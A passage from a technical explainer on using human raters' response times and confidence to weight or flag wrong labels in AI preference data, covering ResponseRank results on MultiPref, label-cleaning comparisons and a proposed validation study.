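With enough labels, the weighted average in the example converges to −0.25. Computing it doesn't require the raters' identities, and each rater can contribute a single choice. Echenique and colleagues also estimate the boundary from the data, using the fact that very fast choices become rarer as the boundary moves outward.

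Echenique and colleagues' target is a statistical quantity, but choosing it is also a value judgement. Adding up preference strengths lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones, which they defend as the utilitarian aim of maximising average benefit. It also means that a minority label counts as evidence, whereas flagging labels for disagreement would mark it as a possible error.

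The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary. If some are more cautious, a slow choice could come from a careful rater with a strong preference, and the method would give it almost no weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adjustments.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on real response times from choices about money. In the real data, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a payment of 0.5 to 9.5 today and a payment of 10 after a delay of one day to one year. The researchers first estimated how each person weighed the amount against the delay, using that person's choices alone, and averaged the results. They then checked how closely each method recovered this average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices.

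The estimate with response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. These correspond to errors of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees. Both estimates were close, as one might expect with only two quantities to weigh. Comparing two numbers and a delay also takes far less reading than comparing two AI outputs.

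### A test on real comparisons of AI outputs

Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions in their method, ResponseRank. They assume only that when the same rater judges two similar comparisons, the faster choice tends to reflect the stronger preference. They train the reward model to reproduce the recorded choices and to give the faster comparison the larger reward gap, without converting seconds into a gap size.

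For two comparisons, let s₁ be the gap that the reward model currently gives in favour of the chosen output in the faster one, and s₂ the same for the slower one. Training raises the probability of the observed ranking:

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1s stand for an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both real gaps above 0, so that the model agrees with the recorded choices. The ranking has a probability of 49% if s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, and 22% if the two gaps are swapped. With only one real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

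Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank in simulations with 50 training comparisons. A diffusion model generated the choices, and the response times came in five groups that differed in speed. ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for training on choices alone. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when they compared times across the groups instead of within them. In these simulations, mixing fast and slow raters made predictions worse than ignoring response times, even though faster choices did reflect stronger preferences.

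Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref for their test on real data. This dataset has 10,461 comparisons of AI outputs, with labels from 227 raters and the time spent on each label. Four people judged each comparison, two of them with a graduate degree in a relevant field. The researchers dropped comparisons with very long outputs and set 2,000 aside for testing. For each remaining comparison, they drew one of the four labels at random, because developers often have only one. They also left out ties, which made up 26% of the labels.

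They trained reward models on several versions of the ranking. One version used response time to rank pairs of comparisons that were similar in length and judged by the same rater. Others used a random order, the rater's own grade of "slight" or "clear", or the agreement among all four raters. They repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

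| Training signal | RewardBench 2 score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 52.6% | ±1.0 |
| Choices and response time | 47.2% | ±2.0 |
| Choices and random rankings | 47.7% | ±1.7 |
| Choices and stated strength | 53.2% | ±1.2 |
| Choices and agreement between raters | 55.6% | ±0.9 |

Ranking by response time lowered the score by 5.4 percentage points compared with ignoring time, and ranking at random lowered it by about as much. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, the two methods were also nearly equal, at 72.4% and 72.2%. Both did better than the standard choices-only model (70.9%) but worse than a choices-only model trained for two passes through the data instead of three (74.2%). So the small gain over the standard model came from the way the ranking loss limits overfitting, and the response times contributed nothing detectable.

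Stated strength didn't help significantly either (p = 0.414). A third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with one of a different grade from the same rater, which left less to learn from. Agreement clearly helped, so the method can use a good signal. However, measuring agreement requires three additional labels for every comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons, but at four labels each, that would still take 2.8 times as many labels.

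They attribute the failure to MultiPref's times covering much more than the choice. Raters also graded the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justified their answers. A rater with an obvious preference could decide in seconds and then spend minutes explaining why.

The correlations in the data support this explanation but also suggest another. For the typical rater, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement between raters, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as the best available measure of preference strength. Among comparisons of similar length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05. Much of this weak relationship between response time and preference strength therefore arose because raters agreed slightly less on longer texts, and a developer can get that information from word counts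 without recording response times.

Even with the correlation of −0.08, response time would be a poor flag. If half of the comparisons were contested, response time would distinguish them from the rest with an AUC of about 0.55.

A form that recorded the moment of choice separately from the later questions would show whether those questions weakened the link between response time and preference strength. If the link stayed weak, reading would be the likelier cause. Kaufmann and colleagues expect that times may be more informative where raters only have to choose, and suggest that better filtering of the times might also help. The test didn't examine whether slow or fast labels were more often wrong, but one result suggests that fast ones might be. When the researchers ranked all raters' times together, the model did worse on MultiPref's own test comparisons than it did with random rankings,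 perhaps because some raters who always work fast give poor labels.

### Preference strength and wrong labels

Response time helps these methods estimate how far apart two outputs are. But flagging a wrong label requires judging whether a particular rater chose the wrong output, and response time doesn't help with that in the basic diffusion model, because errors take as long as correct choices.

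A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences can even make some errors more harmful. Suppose a rater misreads one comparison and chooses an output that the reward model scores 2 below the other. In a second comparison, she chooses the output that the model scores 1 higher. Under ResponseRank's loss, the wrong label pushes the model's scores about 14% harder if it was the faster of the two choices than if it was the slower. The stronger push is reasonable if she chose quickly because she had a strong preference, but harmful if she did so because she skipped a paragraph.

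Response times could still help find wrong labels indirectly, by making the reward model more accurate so that the developer could look for labels that contradict it. If the model gives A a reward 2 higher than B's and the boundary is 1, the probability of a rater choosing B is only 1.8%, so a label preferring B is worth checking. This flag is based on rewards learned from everyone's choices and times, and it works equally well whether this rater took 10 seconds or 100.

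Like any comparison with the majority, such a flag marks unusual tastes and misses factual mistakes that most raters share. If raters quickly choose an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital, a method based on response times also treats their speed as a sign that they strongly prefer it. This accurately estimates what they want at that moment, but it makes the error harder to notice.

Strength also affects how much an error matters. When the gap is near 0, almost half of the choices go to the slightly worse output, but it makes little difference which output wins. Wrong labels are rare when the gap is large, but a developer who wants to avoid large mistakes should look for them there.

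### When raters depart from the model

We can use the reward identity to calculate what happens when raters guess, favour one side or need time to read. In the table, the true gap is always 1, and the boundary is 1 except in the row where it changes.

| Situation | Average choice | Average time | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters follow the basic model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10% of labels are random clicks after 0.1 units | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
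| 10% of labels are random choices after 5 units | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| The starting point is 0.5 closer to the better output | 0.94 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| The starting point is 0.5 closer to the worse output | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| The boundary is 2 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| Reading adds 1 unit to every time | 0.76 | 1.76 | 0.43 |

Quick guesses hardly change the estimate, because they reduce the average choice and the average time by nearly the same proportion. Slow guesses distort it much more. A rater who leaves the page open, comes back and clicks at random adds a lot of time and no information about her preference.

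Echenique and colleagues' weights have the opposite weakness, because they give fast guesses too much influence. A click after 0.1 units has a weight of 9, while a genuine choice at a gap of 1 has an average weight of 1.3. Slow guesses do little harm, since a choice after 5 units has almost no weight. Fast random clicks in both directions cancel out in a very large dataset, but add a lot of noise in a smaller one. They would also distort the estimate of the boundary, which depends on how rare the fastest choices are. A developer would have to remove rapid guesses before using this method, and extremely long times before using the simple ratio.

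A bias in the starting point can make the same preference look almost six times as strong in one comparison as in another. If the bias is towards the output on the left, showing each output on the left half of the time solves the problem on average, because the average choice and the average time over the two arrangements are both 0.61. Random placement doesn't remove other biases, such as one towards the longer output, because an output is the same length on either side. The reward model would learn that bias as part of what raters value.

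Differences in caution are a problem whenever developers pool response times from different people. A rater with a boundary of 2 appears to have half the preference strength of a rater with a boundary of 1, even if they value the outputs identically. Ranking each rater's times separately, as ResponseRank does, avoids this as long as the rater's caution stays the same. But if she becomes less careful during the session, her later choices will look like stronger preferences.

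Reading time may be the hardest problem to fix, because it can reverse the estimated order of two preferences. Suppose one comparison has a gap of 2 and takes 6 units of time to read, and another has a gap of 0.5 and takes 1 unit. The identity gives estimates of 0.15 and 0.24, so the weaker preference looks stronger. Subtracting a fixed amount of time per word wouldn't solve this, because raters tend to skip more of an output they reject, so their reading time depends on their preference. Grouping comparisons by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, can't separate reading time from decision time.

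## How many wrong labels a flag would catch

A signal can separate wrong labels from right ones better than chance and still improve a dataset very little. The benefit depends on how many labels are wrong and on what the developer does with the flagged ones. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

Suppose 250 of a developer's 1,000 labels are wrong by some checkable standard, and a flag marks half of the wrong labels and a quarter of the right ones. If the signal follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong labels, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.68. Confidence and speed together gave the same AUC in Seale-Carlisle and colleagues' study of eyewitnesses.

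| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 187 | 312 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 125 | 563 | 688 | 18% |

Three in five flagged labels are right, and half of the wrong labels escape.

### What to do with the flagged labels

The developer might send the flagged comparisons to a second rater and use her labels instead. If she is wrong on 25% of them, she makes 78 errors. The flag also missed 125, so 203 wrong labels remain, and the developer has paid for 312 new labels to remove 47 errors. But flagged comparisons may be harder than average, especially if the flag picks out slow or doubtful answers. If the second rater is wrong on 40% of them, 250 wrong labels remain, as many as before.

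An expert who is wrong on only 5% of comparisons would leave 141 wrong labels. She would remove one error for every three comparisons she reviewed, compared with one for every five if she chose them at random.

Removal is harder to compare with these options, because it also throws away right labels. A rough measure of a dataset's worth is:

worth = (right labels − wrong labels)² / number of labels

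By this measure, 1,000 error-free labels count as 1,000, and a dataset with half its labels wrong counts as zero. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the signal is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, while the noise grows with the square root of the total number of labels. The measure assumes that each label carries only a little evidence and that errors occur at random.

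| Treatment of the flagged labels | Labels kept | Wrong labels left | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Removal | 688 | 125 | 278 |
| Down-weighting to 31% | 1,000 | 250 | 291 |
| Second rater, 25% errors | 1,000 | 203 | 353 |
| Second rater, 40% errors | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Removal, then 312 new comparisons with 25% errors | 1,000 | 203 | 353 |
| Expert, 5% errors | 1,000 | 141 | 517 |

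Down-weighting does slightly better than removal because the flagged labels still contain some information. The best weight is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the chance that a label is wrong. This value is 0.20 for a flagged label and 0.64 for the others, so a flagged label should count 31% as much as an unflagged one. Replacing the flagged comparisons with new ones works as well as the second rater does at her best, no matter how hard the flagged comparisons are. It also leaves the dataset with fewer close comparisons, an effect this measure doesn't include.

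The same factor appears in a training method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. It is a robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. If every label has a known chance ε of being reversed, the corrected loss is:

((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

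With ε at 0.4, the corrected loss is three times the loss for the recorded label minus twice the loss for the opposite one. The correction removes the bias on average, but these large multipliers make the training signal from each flagged label very noisy.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates a separate weight for each label. In one case, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14. The output marked as better gave the right number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method gave this label a weight of about 0.037, which almost removes it.

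### Removing or reversing labels

A developer could also reverse the flagged labels. In the example, this would correct 125 errors and create 187 new ones. Reversing the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. None of them used response times or raters' confidence, but the results show that removing flagged labels generally worked better than reversing them. One method flagged a label if more than half of a committee of six reward models scored the rejected output higher. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate reward model gave an average score of 6.32 to a language model trained on the original labels. Removing the flagged labels raised the score to 8.48, while reversing them lowered it to 3.18.

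Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the flagged comparisons in another dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a vague question, which reversing the label wouldn't fix. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

They conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their results vary widely. On UltraFeedback, one method removed the labels that fitted worst with reward models trained on the same data. Its average scores were lower than with no cleaning, whether it removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Reward models were used both to clean the data and to score the results, so errors that these models share could go unnoticed.

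In Nahum and colleagues' factual datasets, reversing flagged labels worked better than removing them. This fits the calculation, because most of the labels that their language models confidently contradicted were wrong. Reversing labels isn't justified when only 40% of the flagged ones are wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the reward model scored 0.843 on the RewardBench benchmark after training on clean labels and 0.757 when half of the training labels were arbitrary. If an arbitrary label is right half the time, about a quarter of the labels were wrong, as in the example. Correcting every error would then raise the score by less than nine percentage points, and a second rater who removes 47 of the 250 errors would achieve only part of that gain.

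*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a method for correcting labels by swapping the two outputs at random in 5% to 30% of comparisons. These random errors are as common on obvious comparisons as on close ones, which makes many of them easy to spot. Raters make more of their errors on close comparisons, and several raters may make the same error, so a method can do well in this kind of test and still miss many real mistakes. Real errors may also do more or less damage than random ones.

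### Estimated rates of wrong labels

The share of flagged labels that are wrong depends heavily on how common wrong labels are in the whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the overall share of wrong labels in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

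| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If these were true error rates, about 7% of the labels caught by the example's flag would be wrong in HelpSteer and 56% would be wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer would then do better to reverse the flagged labels in HH-RLHF but keep those in HelpSteer.

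However, Pan and colleagues do not report having people check the flagged labels. In Nahum and colleagues' datasets, experts confirmed far fewer errors than the language models had suggested.

| Dataset | Labels contradicted by the models | Errors that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
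| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

If experts found the same share of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF to be wrong (28% to 62%), the errors would make up 11% to 24% of the dataset, not 39%. That range is only an illustration, because the tasks and methods differ and unflagged labels could also be wrong.

The high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may also be partly because Pan and colleagues model the score of one output at a time. When a rater compares two good outputs, one has to lose, and a model that scores only the loser may reasonably predict that it is good. The label would then look wrong even though the rater chose the better output. The three datasets with low rates include grades for single outputs, which avoid this problem. But a low rate doesn't guarantee correct labels. If an AI system produces the labels and makes the same mistake consistently, a model trained on those labels may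 rarely conflict with them.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend on the standard used to judge them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to classify the rejected outputs in HH-RLHF, and it classified 87.2% of them as safe. These labels would be wrong if "rejected" meant "unsafe", but raters often rejected an output because it was less helpful. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compared attempts by a simulated robot hand to turn a pen. Their labels contradicted the task's known reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Random clicking would contradict it in about 50%, so the raters may have been judging something other than what the reward measured.

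*How Humans Help LLMs* cites several reports of noise above 20% in preference data, so the 25% in the example is plausible. A developer would need to check a random sample of her own labels to estimate how many are wrong.

### Why one cut-off can fail

The example so far treats the flag as a single yes-or-no rule. If that rule is one cut-off on response time, it may miss many errors, because guesses are fast and hard comparisons are slow. Suppose the fastest fifth of 1,000 labels consists of 100 blind clicks, half of which are wrong, and 100 easy decisions, 5% of which are wrong. Then 55 of those 200 labels, or 27.5%, are wrong.

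| Response time | Labels | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth | 200 | 55 | 27.5% |
| Middle three fifths | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Slowest fifth | 200 | 60 | 30% |

If a developer ranks these three groups from fast to slow, response time has an AUC of only 0.51 for finding errors, but it can still help her choose which labels to review. She would find 115 of the 175 errors by reviewing the slowest 200 and the fastest 200 labels, compared with about 80 in the slowest 400 and 70 in a random 400.

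If a rater clicked without reading on an easy comparison, a second label will usually correct the error, but slow answers need an expert or several more raters.

### Adjusting for the rater and the text

Before setting cut-offs, a developer should estimate how long each rater normally takes for a text of a given length. Suppose a rater usually takes 10 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per word. Her expected time is then 80 seconds for a 350-word comparison and 20 seconds for a 50-word one. If she takes 90 seconds over the first and 50 seconds over the second, the second answer is the unusual one, because it took 2.5 times as long as expected.

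This adjustment can change whether a flag selects the more accurate labels or the less accurate ones. In the earlier example of a hurried and a careful rater, flagging the slower half of the pooled labels selected the more accurate half. If the flag instead selected the slower half of each rater's labels, 40% of the flagged labels would be wrong, compared with 20% of the rest.

Response time also depends on position in the session. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each later one. Without an adjustment for practice, a flag for slow answers would mostly flag items from the start of the session. Response time also didn't help distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, as people spent 54 seconds on wrong ones and 55 on right ones.

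Blind clicks need a separate rule based on unadjusted time. A rater who clicks after 2 seconds on every comparison is never unusually fast for herself, so an adjusted flag would miss her. A minimum reading time, like the one test developers use to detect rapid guesses, would catch her.

Adjusting response times helps only if they carry a signal. Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted for both rater and text length, and response times still did no better than random rankings.

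### The slowest labels are not the costliest

A wrong label matters more when one output is much better than the other. In the basic diffusion model with a boundary of 1, a rater chooses the worse output with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2v)), where v is both the drift and the reward gap. The expected loss from her choice is therefore:

expected loss = v / (1 + exp(2v))

| Reward gap v | Chance of an error | Mean decision time | Expected loss |
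|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 0.98 | 0.094 |
| 0.64 | 22% | 0.88 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.48 | 0.036 |

Decisions take longest on ties, where choosing either output causes no loss. The expected loss peaks at a gap of about 0.64, where errors are still fairly common and already matter. A developer who reviewed the slowest labels would spend much of her effort on comparisons where the answer makes little difference. She couldn't use response time to find comparisons near the peak either, since decisions there are only 12% faster than ties on average, and individual decision times vary far more than that.

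This calculation uses the raters' own preferences to measure how serious an error is. If raters share a false belief, the gap they perceive reflects how attractive the false answer is, but not how much harm it could do. If they quickly and confidently chose a wrong medical dose, that error could do more harm than any in the table.

### Side effects of a flag

Removing slow labels also removes close comparisons, from which a reward model learns fine distinctions. In the earlier pool of easy and hard comparisons, 14% of labels were wrong. Deleting every hard comparison would reduce that to 2%, but it would leave the reward model no close comparisons to learn from. Removal can also change whose preferences count. Without an adjustment for reading speed, a flag would remove more labels from slow readers. Removing inconsistent raters had a similar effect in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, where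 it changed some majority verdicts.

The flag would miss most errors that raters share and feel sure of. Suppose 60 of the 250 wrong labels come from a common false belief, and the flag marks them no more often than right labels. It would miss 45 of them, and a second rater with the same belief would repeat the error on the other 15. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions also bias many raters' labels in the same direction. If tiredness makes everyone on a shift favour shorter outputs, a second rater from that shift won't correct the error.

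A flag may also change how raters behave. If raters learn that the platform flags answers given in under 10 seconds, those who guess can wait 10 seconds before clicking. The flag would then miss their guesses, and the labels would be no better. If slow answers lead to unpaid extra work, careful raters may start to hurry. Confidence ratings have the same weakness, because raters who have to justify every doubtful answer will soon report that they are sure.

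Platforms can reduce the temptation by basing pay on checked accuracy or consistency instead of time. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes measuring how consistently raters answer and models how a company could base bonuses on that. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked labels per rater. With a single all-or-nothing bonus, the loss shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

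### A study that would test a flag

Yeh and Li note that, without verified labels, nobody can count how many errors a cleaning method misses or how many correct labels it flags. They call for a benchmark in which people have verified at least some of the labels. To test whether response time and confidence can flag wrong labels, researchers would need such a benchmark that also recorded how long raters took.

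A study could have 200 raters judge 40 comparisons each, drawn from a set of 400 for which experts have established the better output. That gives 8,000 labels, or 20 per comparison. If a quarter are wrong, the standard error of an AUC would be below 0.01 with independent labels, but somewhat larger in practice because labels from the same rater or comparison are not independent. The set should include obvious comparisons, close ones, popular misconceptions and persuasive wrong outputs, since each may produce a different pattern of response times.

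The form should record when the comparison appears, when the rater is active on the page and when she chooses. It should ask for confidence only after the choice, on a separate screen, and for grades and explanations after that. This order avoids the problem with MultiPref's times. The researchers could tell a random half of the raters that the platform uses their response times, then check whether those raters wait before answering and whether the flag still works.

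The same raters could also judge 200 further comparisons of tone or style, then repeat some of them a few weeks later with the outputs in a different order. This would test the flag against the raters' own considered views. If the flag works by this standard, raters should reverse flagged labels more often than unflagged ones.

The analysis should first predict errors from information a developer already has, such as text length, each rater's record on planted comparisons, agreement between raters and the scores of an existing reward model. Adding response time alone, confidence alone and then both would show how much each improves the prediction. With 20 labels per comparison, the researchers could also check whether slow answers to the same comparison are wrong more often than fast ones. They should choose cut-offs using 150 of the raters and 300 of the comparisons and test them on the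 rest, because a cut-off can easily fail on new data, as the 10-to-12-second rule for eyewitnesses did.

Finally, the researchers should train reward models after removing, down-weighting or correcting the flagged labels. For comparison, they should do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen labels, and to an equal number chosen by a flag that uses neither response times nor confidence. If the flag that uses times and confidence does no better than the one that doesn't, developers have no reason to collect either.
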